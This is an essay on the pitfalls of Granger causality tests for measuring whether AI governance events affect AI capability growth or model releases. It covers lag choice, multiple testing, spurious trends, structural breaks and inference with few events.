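AIC and BIC measure how well the equations fit as a whole. Much of that fit usually comes from short-term momentum in each series, which one or two lags may capture. If a policy takes nine months to affect releases, the lags needed to detect its effect could improve the overall fit so little that neither criterion would select them.

The analyst also needs to consider how long the effect should take. If a training run lasts four months and testing takes another two, a rule that changes how companies train their next model can't affect releases for about six months, so a test with three monthly lags can't detect it. A rule that requires a review before release could affect the next month's count. Changes inside a company may take longer than either. The Seoul commitments, for example, gave companies nine months to publish their frameworks.

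With 60 months of data, including nine lags of both series would use 19 coefficients and leave 32 degrees of freedom. The analyst could instead include only the lags that make sense for the policy. With three lags of Y, and X at lags six to nine, the regression has eight coefficients and 43 degrees of freedom. The analyst should check that three lags of Y are enough, to avoid the problem with the six-month release cycle. Sylvester and colleagues propose dealing with this by keeping the lags of Y at the maximum and varying only the lags of X.

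The time since an event also limits how long a delay the test can detect. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so data up to November 2026 can't show an effect that takes a year, whatever lag the analyst chooses.

Selecting lags by argument is only safe if the analyst makes the argument before seeing the results. An analyst who has seen a significant result at lag seven can always think of a reason why compliance would take seven months.

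### Trying lags until one works

Bruns and Stern were also concerned with deliberate selection. Because journals prefer significant results, a researcher might estimate the regressions with many lags and publish only those that reject the null hypothesis. This is a form of p-hacking, which means choosing among analyses by their p-values. Readers see one reasonable-looking lag and can't tell that others were tried.

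Bruns and Stern looked for false positives caused by using too many lags in the large literature on whether energy use Granger-causes economic output, or the reverse. They used meta-regression, which relates the results of many studies to features of those studies, such as the amount of data and the number of lags. If an effect is real, studies with more data should find it more clearly. If it comes from using too many lags, significance should instead rise with the number of lags. They found evidence that false positives may be common in this literature, and no evidence of a genuine relationship between energy and output as these studies tested it.

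Common software also makes it easy to p-hack by accident. The Granger function in statsmodels, a widely used Python library, runs four versions of the test at every lag up to the chosen maximum, so one command with a maximum of 12 lags gives 48 p-values. The four versions usually agree, but that still leaves 12 chances to find a significant result. Korfiatis's software, when given a range of lags, reports only the lag with the smallest p-value for each pair of series, and by default it leaves out pairs with no significant result.

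Sylvester and colleagues propose choosing the lag with the smallest p-value. In their noisiest simulations, the chosen lag was within about two lags of the true delay on average, while AIC, BIC and a third criterion missed by 10 to 13 lags. But they measured this only on pairs in which X affected Y. The method is useful for estimating a delay once an effect is established, but it is misleading as a test of whether there is an effect because, as they acknowledge, it doesn't control the rate of false positives.

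The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It would have changed the conclusions of Korfiatis's main example. The software tested all 12 directed pairs among four Canadian series and found four significant at the 5% level. Korfiatis suggests that they form a plausible causal chain in the labour market:

| Link | p-value | Below 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.0042? |
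|---|---|---|
| Employment → unemployment | 0.000003 | Yes |
| Productivity → real wages | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Employment → productivity | 0.0127 | No |
| Real wages → unemployment | 0.0387 | No |

After the correction, only two separate links remain, and the chain through productivity and wages disappears. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, gives the same result. Korfiatis says both corrections may be warranted but applies neither. The example also tests the raw series, although the paper advises checking first that the data are stationary.

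A study of AI policy could easily involve many more tests, since four possible dates for a law, three ways of coding it and four measures of AI development make 48 combinations. If the law had no effect, an analyst who tried them all at one lag would expect two or three significant results. Trying each at 1 to 12 lags makes 576 tests and about 29 false positives. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0001, which few real effects could reach in such short series. It is better to choose one main combination in advance, publish that choice, and report any others as checks.

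### Do research papers predict training compute?

Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, ran a Granger test on one of the development series that a policy study would use. The outcome was the largest training compute for any model in each quarter, from Epoch AI's database. The predictor was the number of research preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Software sorted 20,000 preprints and 10,000 US patent records from 2016 to 2026 into eight topics by the similarity of their wording.

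Bin Ramli removed the trends by converting both series to quarterly changes in their logarithms, which are roughly percentage growth rates. Bin Ramli then tested each of the eight topics separately, using two lags. None of the results was significant. The p-values ranged from 0.14 for data engineering to 0.81 for large language models, the topic one would most expect to predict training compute.

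The paper's conclusion that the volume of publications alone does not predict surges in compute is too strong. The eight p-values are what one would expect if publications had no effect, but they are also compatible with a modest one. The period contains a little over 40 quarters, so each regression had at most about 35 degrees of freedom. To be significant, past publications would have had to explain about 16% of the variation that past compute left unexplained. If the true figure were 10%, the test would have missed the effect more often than not.

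Errors in the data make small effects even harder to find. On Epoch AI's trend, compute grows only about 1.5-fold a quarter, which is less than the error in many estimates for single models. Converting to quarterly changes makes this worse, because one overestimate produces a false surge in its own quarter and a false slump in the next. The publication counts are also noisy, because 20,000 preprints spread over eight topics and more than 40 quarters average only about 60 per topic per quarter. In a random sample, a count of that size would typically vary by 13% by chance.

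Another result in the paper casts doubt on whether the counts track research at all. Bin Ramli calculated the time shift that best aligned the patent series with the preprint series. In every topic the patents came first, by 2.5 years for statistical machine learning and by eight years for neural network layers. Companies are unlikely to have patented neural network designs eight years before researchers wrote papers about them.

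Data coverage is a better explanation. According to the paper, patent applications typically take 18 to 36 months to reach public databases, so the most recent filings are probably missing and the patent series peaks too early. The preprint series jumps in 2026, which the paper attributes to index updates. Both distortions widen the gap between the peaks. Shifting a ten-year series by eight years also leaves only about ten quarters of overlap, so the match rests on very little data. Bin Ramli notes that the pattern is specific to this sample, but the Granger test uses the same preprint counts.

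Before testing whether frameworks predict releases, an analyst of AI policy can use the same check to see whether the data reproduce a known sequence, such as company announcements coming before press coverage of them. If that order is wrong, neither a positive nor a negative Granger result means much.

Bin Ramli reports the test in only one direction. The reverse direction seems at least as plausible, since a large new model can prompt researchers to write about it.

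### Do one country's papers predict another's?

Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, applied Granger tests to 26 years of annual data on countries' shares of AI publications. Hung tested all 12 directed pairs among China, the United States, the EU and India.

Two results were significant at the 5% level. The American share helped predict the Chinese share (p = 0.017), and the EU's share helped predict the American share (p = 0.039). China's share fell just short of significance as a predictor of the American share (p = 0.061). The first result does not by itself show that Chinese research follows America's lead.

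However, neither result meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0042. Twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average even if no country's share predicted any other's. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%, and the chance of two or more would be 12%. Hung makes most of these points and rightly treats the findings as hypotheses for further research, since an advocate of either country could otherwise quote them as proof.

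Another problem with shares is that they must add up to 100%, so one country's share can't rise unless another's falls. The textbook chapter *Compositional data analysis* (2021) warns that such data necessarily contain many negative correlations, whether or not the underlying quantities are related. In Hung's data, for example, China's gains in 2004, 2006 and 2022 coincided with the three largest falls in the American share.

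The same arithmetic can produce a Granger result. Suppose America publishes 100 papers every year, whatever happens elsewhere. China and the rest of the world also start at 100 each, so each of the three has a 33.3% share. When China's output surges, it rises to 150 papers one year and 200 the next. When the rest of the world's output surges, it rises to 150 and then falls back to 100.

| | Start | One year later | Two years later |
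|---|---|---|---|
| American share, Chinese surge | 33.3% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| American share, surge elsewhere | 33.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% |

After one year, the American share is the same in both cases, so its past values don't predict whether it will fall further or recover. China's share does predict this, because it has risen in one case and fallen in the other. China's share therefore Granger-causes the American share, even though American researchers publish exactly 100 papers a year regardless of what happens elsewhere.

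The usual remedy is to replace shares with log-ratios, such as the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese papers. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) explains that log-ratios also deal with a second problem, that results for shares depend on what else is in the total. Hung recalculated the shares so that 12 countries and blocs added up to 100%. This total counts France, Germany and Spain twice, individually and as part of the EU, so a change in German output would alter the American share more than it should. The ratio of American to Chinese papers would stay the same. But a ratio can't show which of the two countries changed. In the example, the count of American papers stays constant, which would show that American output hadn't changed.

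In tests of export controls, counting Chinese and American frontier model releases separately avoids a problem with the obvious outcome, China's share of frontier models. That share would rise if American companies delayed a few releases for their own reasons, even if nothing changed in China.

Hung's series would have been hard to test even as separate counts. China's share rose from 5% in 2000 to 36% in 2025, while America's fell from 28% to 12%. Two series with such strong trends can appear to predict each other even if they aren't shares of the same total.

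## Trends that make unrelated series seem to predict each other

AI capability has risen for years, and so has the number of laws, orders and company frameworks meant to steer it. Because both trend upward, a Granger test can falsely indicate that one predicts the other.

### Unrelated random walks

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. It has a unit root, which means shocks never fade, because every later value builds on them. It can drift upwards for years by chance, so two unrelated random walks often look connected.

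Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often an ordinary regression finds a relationship between unrelated series. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and tested at the 5% level whether one explained the other. They got 76 false positives in 100 runs, when a sound test would give about five. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, the figure rose to 96.

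The usual formula for the standard error counts 50 observations as 50 separate pieces of evidence. In a random walk, each value mostly repeats the one before, so 50 observations contain much less evidence than that. A t-statistic normally has to exceed about 2 to be significant, but Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold in their simulation should have been 11.2.

They also gave a real example, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending from 1947 to 1962. The regression explained 99% of the variation when run on levels (the values themselves) but none when run on year-to-year changes. In the simulations, using changes cut the false positives with one explanatory variable from 76 to 8.

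Series without a unit root can also produce false positives. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, repeated the exercise with stationary series that return slowly to their average. When 75% of each series' deviation from its average carried over to the next period, 29% of regressions on 100 observations gave a false positive. When 90% carried over, the rate was 52%. Using 10,000 observations made almost no difference. But if one of the two series had no persistence, the rate stayed near 5%, even when the other was a random walk. This favors pulse coding, because a column of isolated 1s has little persistence, while steps and running totals have a lot.

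### The same failure in a Granger test

Granger and colleagues recommend adding past values of the outcome to the regression, which a Granger test already does. This helps, but it isn't always enough. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, found that the F-test often gives false positives for causality between two independent series if either is nonstationary.

Econometricians disagree about how many of these false results a better test equation would prevent. Cook (2008), in *Further analysis of spurious causality*, argues that the false results depend heavily on leaving out deterministic terms, such as an intercept and a time trend. Rodriguez-Caballero and Ventosa-Santaulària (2014), in *Granger Causality and Unit Roots*, reply that including these terms doesn't rule out false results, and they advise against using the test at all on series with unit roots.

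In the case closest to AI policy, one series has a unit root and the other fluctuates around a steady trend. If governance events arrive at random, their running total is a random walk with upward drift, which has a unit root, and log capability may well follow a steady trend. *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes* shows that for such a pair the F-statistic grows in proportion to the number of observations, so more data would make a false positive more likely.

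### How a count of laws can stand in for the calendar

Suppose that log capability C follows a straight line, and that governance events come at fairly regular intervals, so that their running total N does too:

Cₜ = a + gt + uₜ

Nₜ = ht + vₜ

Here t is the month, g is the monthly growth in capability, h is the number of events per month, and u and v are unrelated random deviations. Neither series affects the other. But last month's total reveals roughly what month it is, because t = (Nₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁)/h + 1. Substituting this into the equation for capability gives

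Cₜ = (a + g) + (g/h)Nₜ₋₁ + [uₜ − (g/h)vₜ₋₁]

The total now appears to drive capability, with a coefficient of g/h. A Granger test also includes past capability as a predictor, and past capability, like the total, roughly indicates the date. The regression gives more weight to whichever of the two tracks the date more closely.

Suppose a capability score rises by one point a month and typically deviates from its trend line by two points, while the running total of governance events rises by one every two months and typically deviates from its line by half an event. Capability is then typically two months ahead of or behind its line, and the total is one month ahead or behind. A regression that forecasts capability from one lag of each series puts about 80% of the weight on the total, so each new event seems to add 1.6 points to the next month's score. Adding the total to the regression cuts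 the variance of the forecast errors by 40%, from about 8.0 to 4.8. With 60 months of data, a 7% cut would be statistically significant.

The obvious remedy is to add t to both regressions. This time trend then accounts for the growth, so the total no longer improves the prediction.

A straight-line trend works only while growth is steady. Suppose capability grows by 8 points a year for two years and by 15 points a year for the next two. The best-fitting straight line is 3.5 points too high in the middle and 3.5 points too low at both ends. If lawmakers also became busier halfway through, the running total of governance events has a similar bend and can appear to predict the growth that the line misses. A curved trend would fit better, but a more flexible trend also absorbs more of any gradual policy effect.

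### Testing for a unit root

Textbooks advise checking for a unit root before choosing a remedy. The most common check is the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test, which fits

change in Yₜ = a + dt + τYₜ₋₁ + past changes in Y + error

If τ is negative, a series that is above its trend tends to fall back towards it. The null hypothesis is that τ is zero, which means the series has a unit root and doesn't tend to return to its trend. The t-statistic doesn't follow its usual distribution under the null, so with a trend term and about 50 observations it has to be below roughly −3.5, rather than −2, to reject the null.

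The KPSS test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary. In *Testing for Granger Causality*, a guide for practitioners, Giles (2011) recommends running both tests as a cross-check.

Analysts often can't tell whether a short series has a unit root or returns slowly to a trend. Suppose capability loses 10% of any deviation from its trend each month, so that half the deviation is gone in under seven months. This series has no unit root, but with 60 months of data the ADF test would detect that only about one time in ten. On the same data, the KPSS test may fail to reject its null hypothesis that the series is stationary around a trend, so the analyst can't rule out either possibility. More observations within the same five years wouldn't help much, because the tests' power depends mainly on how many times the series has had the chance to return to its trend.

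### Differencing and its cost

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous month. In the example, this gives

Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁ = g + uₜ − uₜ₋₁

Differencing turns the trend into a constant, so the total can no longer act as a proxy for it. Differencing loses only one month of data, but it also makes the series noisier. Each change contains the random deviations of two months, so the noise variance doubles from 4 to 8, while monthly growth is still one point. Giles notes that extra lags can usually deal with the correlation this creates between one month's error and the next, but a short series has room for only a few.

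The dispute over whether money predicts national income depended partly on whether analysts used levels or growth rates. Christiano and Ljungqvist found in 1988 that money predicted output in log levels but not in growth rates. They argued that the growth-rate test lacked the power to detect the relationship. Similarly, an analyst who finds no link between safety frameworks and monthly changes in a capability index may have missed a real one because the test had too little power.

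### Cointegration

Differencing also removes any information in the gap between the levels of two series. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary, so that they never drift far apart. For example, lawmakers might pass new AI rules whenever capability gets too far ahead of existing rules. The number of rules and the capability index would then rise together, and the size of the gap would predict the next rule.

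An error-correction model includes this gap as an explanatory variable:

change in Nₜ = α(Nₜ₋₁ − θCₜ₋₁) + past changes in both series + error

where θ is the usual number of rules per point of capability and α is the share of the gap that closes each month, with a minus sign. As Chen and Wang warn, a model in differences alone generally leaves this term out. The analyst would then miss the main way in which capability predicts governance.

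If two series are cointegrated, at least one must Granger-cause the other. In this example, capability predicts rules, but the rules may have no effect on capability. Cointegration is therefore not evidence that governance slows AI down.

Many researchers test for cointegration first and let the result decide which model to use. In *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*, Clarke and Mirza simulated this practice with 50 to 400 observations. In some cases the false-positive rate for Granger causality came close to 100%. In one of the worst cases, which paired a stationary series with an unrelated random walk, all three versions of the practice gave false positives more than 40% of the time at every sample size. This happened because the first test often found cointegration that wasn't there, which led to the use of an error-correction model with a built-in connection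 between the series.

### The Toda–Yamamoto procedure

A method that doesn't depend on these preliminary tests would avoid the problem, but the ordinary Granger test on levels does depend on them. Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, worked out when the test's usual critical values are valid and called their results "not encouraging", because validity depends on how many unit roots the system contains.

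Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, found a way to keep the data in levels and still use standard critical values. As Giles sets it out, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Use the ADF and KPSS tests to find d, the number of times the most persistent series needs differencing to become stationary. This is usually 0 or 1.
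2. Fit a VAR to the levels and choose the number of lags, p, with AIC or BIC. Add lags if the errors are still correlated over time.
3. Fit the VAR again with p + d lags of each series, still in levels.
4. Test whether the coefficients on the first p lags of X are all zero, and leave the last d lags out of the test.

Giles applied this method to monthly prices of Arabica and Robusta coffee. The information criteria selected three lags, but he needed six to remove the correlation in the errors. Both series had to be differenced once to remove their trends, so he fitted a seventh lag and left it out of the test. Past Arabica prices improved forecasts of Robusta prices at the 10% significance level, and almost at the 5% level. He found no significant result in the other direction.

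The extra lag works because of a small piece of algebra. With p = 1 and d = 1, the terms in X are

c₁Xₜ₋₁ + c₂Xₜ₋₂ = c₁(Xₜ₋₁ − Xₜ₋₂) + (c₁ + c₂)Xₜ₋₂

The coefficient under test, c₁, now applies only to the change in X, and the level of X appears only in the untested lag term. If X is a random walk, its change is stationary, so the standard distribution holds in large samples. If the series have trends, the equation still needs a trend term.

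With 60 months of data and three lags, adding a fourth lag of both series only reduces the degrees of freedom from 50 to 47. Clarke and Mirza found that this extra-lag method controlled false positives more consistently than methods that test for cointegration first. But every method they tried produced too many false positives, and the problem was worse in small samples.

A larger drawback of the Toda–Yamamoto test is that it can't detect effects that work through the level of X. *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test*, a critique by the econometric software maker Estima, simulates a series Y that closes 2.5% of the gap between itself and X each period. With 500 observations, the Toda–Yamamoto test detected this effect in about 10% of runs, while the ordinary Granger test detected it in 80%. Simulated critical values confirmed that the 80% figure was roughly right.

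This limitation is severe for a step-coded law. The step changes only once, so the differences under test are zero except in the first few months after the law. With p = 3, the test shows whether those three months were unusual. If the law lowered the outcome permanently, the untested lag would absorb most of the effect.

### A break that looks like a unit root

All these remedies assume that the trend stays the same. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that if a series fluctuates around a line that shifts or changes slope once, standard tests can't reject a unit root, even with unlimited data. After the break, the series never returns to the old line, so the break resembles a shock that never faded.

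Perron developed unit root tests that allow for one break and applied them to American economic data. He allowed for a drop in level at the crash of 1929 in the long historical series, and a change of slope after 1973 in postwar output. With these breaks included, he rejected a unit root for most of the series that had seemed to have one.

If AI capability growth sped up in 2024, the ADF test will probably indicate a unit root, and the analyst will difference the data. Differencing turns the change of slope into a lasting jump in the growth rate, which has the same shape as a governance event coded as 0 before it happens and 1 afterward. The analyst could then easily mistake the speedup for an effect of the event.

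Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, simulated pairs of independent series whose slopes changed at different dates. With 50 observations and no differencing, 99% of Granger tests gave a false positive. They also proved that differencing doesn't solve the problem in large samples. Their equations had no intercept or trend, so 99% overstates the rate for an analyst who includes both. Still, Zhang and Zhang (2011) found spurious causality between a series with a broken trend and an unrelated series with a random trend, with or without those terms. The rate depended on the sample size and the size of the break.

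The extra-lag method protects against only half of this problem. Bauer and Maynard (2010) proved in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing* that a version of it remains valid in large samples when the average of X shifts, as it does in a step-coded column. Their proof doesn't cover breaks in the outcome, which is capability in a test of whether governance affects capability. For a short series with a break, Giles recommends keeping the Toda–Yamamoto procedure and adding a dummy variable for the break, which requires knowing when the break happened.

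### Did capability growth speed up?

The clearest evidence of a break in the trend comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores over time, joined at the date that best fit the data, April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

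*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes the statistical framework behind such an index. The framework doesn't assume any particular path of capability over time, so the bend must come from the benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also report that it can detect rapid accelerations. They estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a change in the pace of research could bend the trend without any change in policy.

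METR's time horizon also suggests an acceleration, but at a different date. METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for the period since 2023, though part of the difference comes from the new task set. Epoch AI looked for a break in METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, six months later than in its own index.

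| Series | Method | Earlier pace | Later pace | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two lines with one break | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Separate trends for two periods | Doubling about every 7 months since 2019 | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | 2023, chosen by METR |
| METR's time horizon | Epoch AI's search for a break | | 40% faster than before | October 2024 |

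Growth was fairly clearly faster after 2024 than before, but it is much less clear that it changed at a single date. Fitting a model with one break will produce a date even if growth accelerates smoothly. If the acceleration is constant, the best-fitting date is the middle of the data. Epoch AI's index starts in about 2022 and the analysis appeared in December 2025, so April 2024 is close to the break date that constant acceleration would have produced.

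Some of the acceleration in METR's series may also come from the tasks, since Fithian's results imply that the horizon rises unusually fast between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon near the bottom of that range, so models crossed most of it while the trend seemed to steepen.

### Events near a break

Suppose Epoch AI's two lines are exactly right and no policy had any effect. The index rises by 0.67 points a month through March 2024 and 1.25 points a month after that. An analyst with data from April 2022 to March 2026 compares average growth before and after a step-coded event. The table shows the results for four events, leaving out lags to keep the arithmetic simple.

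| Event | Step starts | Growth before | Growth after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 0.67 | 1.13 | +0.47 |
| Political deal on the EU AI Act | December 2023 | 0.67 | 1.17 | +0.50 |
| Seoul safety commitments | May 2024 | 0.69 | 1.25 | +0.56 |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | January 2025 | 0.83 | 1.25 | +0.42 |

Each of the four events appears to have sped up AI by at least 70% of the true change in growth, including both President Biden's executive order and President Trump's decision to revoke it. If growth had slowed in April 2024 instead of speeding up, all four would have appeared to slow AI down.

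A full Granger test would remove some of this false effect by controlling for past growth. Much of it would probably remain, because growth in a single month is a noisy measure of the underlying rate, especially in a series of record values that stays flat between releases.

Following Giles's advice, the analyst could add a second step that starts at the break. For the Seoul commitments, the two columns would then differ in only one month out of 48, so the regression could barely separate them. The standard error on the commitments would be about 3.5 times as large as without the extra column. When an event is this close to the break, the analyst can't tell from the data whether it caused the acceleration, because the break column would also absorb a real effect. The revocation came nine months after the break, so its standard error would grow by only about a third.

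Uncertainty about the date of the break makes this worse. The revocation follows nine months of fast growth if the break was in April 2024, but only three if it was in October. If growth instead accelerated smoothly, a step at either date would miss some of the acceleration, which the regression could then attribute to the event column.

### Rolling windows

A rolling-window test runs the Granger test on a short stretch of data, such as 24 months, then moves the stretch forward one month and repeats the test. Researchers use it mainly to see whether a relationship holds throughout the period or only for part of it. It can also help when there is a break in the trend, because growth is steady in any window entirely before or after the break.

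For the revocation, a window from April 2024 to March 2026 contains nine months before the event and 15 months after it, all with growth of 1.25 points a month. In this window, the apparent effect falls from 0.42 to zero. No comparable window exists for the Seoul commitments, because any window that includes them and avoids the break starts in April 2024 or later, and so has at most one month before them. If a window excludes an event's date, the regression can't estimate the event's effect, because the step column is all zeros or all ones.

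Short windows also have little power. With one lag, a 24-month window leaves 20 degrees of freedom, and governance events would have to explain about 18% of the remaining variation to be significant, compared with 7% in a 60-month series. The 48 months in the example contain 25 such windows, so one or two may be significant by chance. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so a chance result is likely to appear in several in a row. Significance in five consecutive windows around a new law may therefore come from the same few unusual months.

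## What a handful of events can show

For estimating the effect of governance events, a 60-month series with five events is closer to a sample of five than a sample of 60.

### An average of five months

Suppose the analyst uses pulse coding with one lag. The coefficient on governance events is then roughly the average residual (the part of progress that past progress doesn't explain) in the five months that follow an event, minus the average residual in the other 55. If s is the standard deviation of the monthly noise,

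standard error ≈ s√(1/5 + 1/55) ≈ 0.47s

Almost all of the standard error comes from having only five events. Extending the series to 120 months with no new events would reduce it only to 0.46s, while two more events within the original 60 months would reduce it to 0.40s. A test with three lags has three such coefficients, each still estimated from an average over five months.

Having so few events also makes the p-value unreliable. The usual p-values assume that averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and five events are too few to rely on that. In an invented example, a record capability score jumps by six points in ten of 60 months and stays flat in the other 50, for reasons unrelated to policy. If there is only one event, a jump in the next month gives a t-statistic of about 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level. Since one month in six has a jump, the test gives a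 false positive one time in six instead of the intended one in 20.

With five events, the false-positive rate in this example falls to about 3%, but the test can no longer detect a slowdown. Even if the record doesn't move in any of the five months that follow an event, the t-statistic is only about −1. The record would also not move in five months picked at random 39% of the time, so this result is too common to count as evidence.

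Analysts often take the precaution of using robust standard errors, which allow the noise to be larger in some observations than in others, but this makes things worse. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a policy with no effect, applied to between one and five "treated" units and not to 100 others. A robust test at the 5% level gave a false positive 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five. With one treated unit, the regression fits that unit exactly, so its residual is zero and the standard error includes no noise from treated units. Alvarez and colleagues stress that the problem comes from the number of treated units, not their share of the sample.

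### Georgia's scholarship

Economists face the same problem when only a few states change a law. *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* (Conley and Taber, 2011) studies regressions that compare the change in states that adopted a policy with the change in states that didn't. It shows that the estimate equals the true effect plus noise from the adopting states. Adding more states without the policy doesn't reduce that noise, but it does show how large the noise usually is.

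The method compares the policy's estimated effect with results from states that didn't adopt it. For each of those states, the analyst uses the residuals to calculate the effect the policy would seem to have had if that state had adopted it on the same date. These false effects show what chance produces, and the real estimate is significant only if it is extreme compared with them. The method requires the noise in the adopting states to resemble the noise elsewhere.

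Conley and Taber applied the method to Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which from 1993 paid tuition at public colleges in the state for students with good grades. They used survey data on about 35,000 young people, with 40 other states and the District of Columbia for comparison. College attendance in Georgia rose by an estimated 7.8 percentage points. The conventional 95% confidence interval, which clusters errors by state, was 5.8 to 9.7 points. Conley and Taber's method gave an interval of −1 to 21 points, which includes zero. When they added nine more states with similar scholarships, their interval was 1.2 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero.

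They also simulated 100 groups over ten periods. The true effect was as large as one standard deviation of the noise added in each period.

| Groups that changed policy | Clustered test wrongly rejects the true effect | Conley and Taber's test wrongly rejects it | Power of Conley and Taber's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 4% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 83% |

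The correction makes the p-values valid, but it can't add the missing information. With a single policy change, the corrected test misses this fairly large effect six times out of seven.

### Three events in four days

There can be even fewer separate events than entries in the events column. On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. On 1 and 2 November, governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

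Monthly data can't separate the effects of the code and the executive order, because both came in the same month. The summit has a separate pulse column only because a new month began two days after the order. If each event can affect the following six months, the order's window runs from November to April and the summit's from December to May. The windows share five months, so any difference between the two estimates comes from the noise in November and May. Including both events makes the standard error on each about 80% larger than including only one.

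The practical solution is to treat all three as one event. If the analyst dates the ten events in the earlier table by adoption and merges those with overlapping six-month windows, only six clusters remain. The last cluster is in June 2026, and its window has not ended.

### The smallest effect a test could detect

An analyst can calculate before running a test how large an effect would have to be for the test to detect it. Suppose each event changes monthly progress by the same amount for six months. The smallest effect that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power is

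(1.96 + 0.84) × s / √m

where m is the total number of months in the windows. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The extra 0.84 puts the true effect far enough beyond that threshold for 80% of estimates to pass it.

Five separate events give 30 months of data and a detectable effect of 0.51s. If the events fall into two clusters, there are only 12 months, and each cluster needs an effect of 0.81s to be detected. The table also shows the results if the noise has a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next. The last column converts the first set of results into releases. GovAI's four companies averaged 3.9 releases a month, and if releases arrive at random, the standard deviation is the square root of 3.9, or about two.

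| Events | Months in windows | Detectable effect | Detectable effect if noise persists | Detectable change in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate | 30 | 0.51s | 0.78s | 26% |
| Two clusters | 12 | 0.81s | 1.24s | 41% |
| One | 6 | 1.14s | 1.75s | 58% |

Even in the best case, the events would be detectable only if each one eliminated about a quarter of all releases for half a year. The real threshold is higher because these figures treat normal progress as known. Estimating normal progress from the rest of a 60-month series raises the smallest detectable effect to 0.72s for five events and 0.90s for two clusters.

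Clustering reduces the test's power less if the effects of simultaneous events add up. With three equal events in one cluster and two in the other, the test could detect an effect of 0.32s per event, because the combined effects are larger. But this assumes that all five events have the same effect. If an executive order slows AI development and its revocation speeds it up, pooling them under one coefficient could give an estimate of zero.

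### A six-week delay

A delay at Anthropic gives some idea of how large an effect to expect. In November 2026, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

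The delay seems to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and considers it slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, since a six-week delay can make a company lose its lead without much changing the pace of the field.

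A delay of two or three days is far too short for five events to reveal. Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If it typically deviates from its trend by two points, the smallest effect five events could reveal, 0.51s, is about one point, or 25 days of growth. Detecting a three-day delay would require about 340 separate events. The forecast comes from a model and could be badly wrong, but even a delay five times as long would probably go unnoticed.

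Rules that directly restrict AI research might have larger effects. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models, and Amodei proposed requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Lifland's figures are similar, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. These delays would build up over successive generations of models, so a six-month window would miss much of them.

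### Placebo dates

A test on a single worldwide series has to use other months for comparison, because there are no unaffected states. Finance researchers use other days in a similar way when they study how one company's share price reacted to one piece of news. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, found that the standard test performs poorly in that setting, so they compare the unexplained return on the event day with those on earlier days. Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, address the same problem with a permutation test, which judges a result by reshuffling the data.

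For AI governance, an analyst could compare average growth in the six months before and after an event, then repeat the calculation at placebo dates. The p-value is the share of dates, including the real one, with a result at least as extreme as the real event's. This test doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve.

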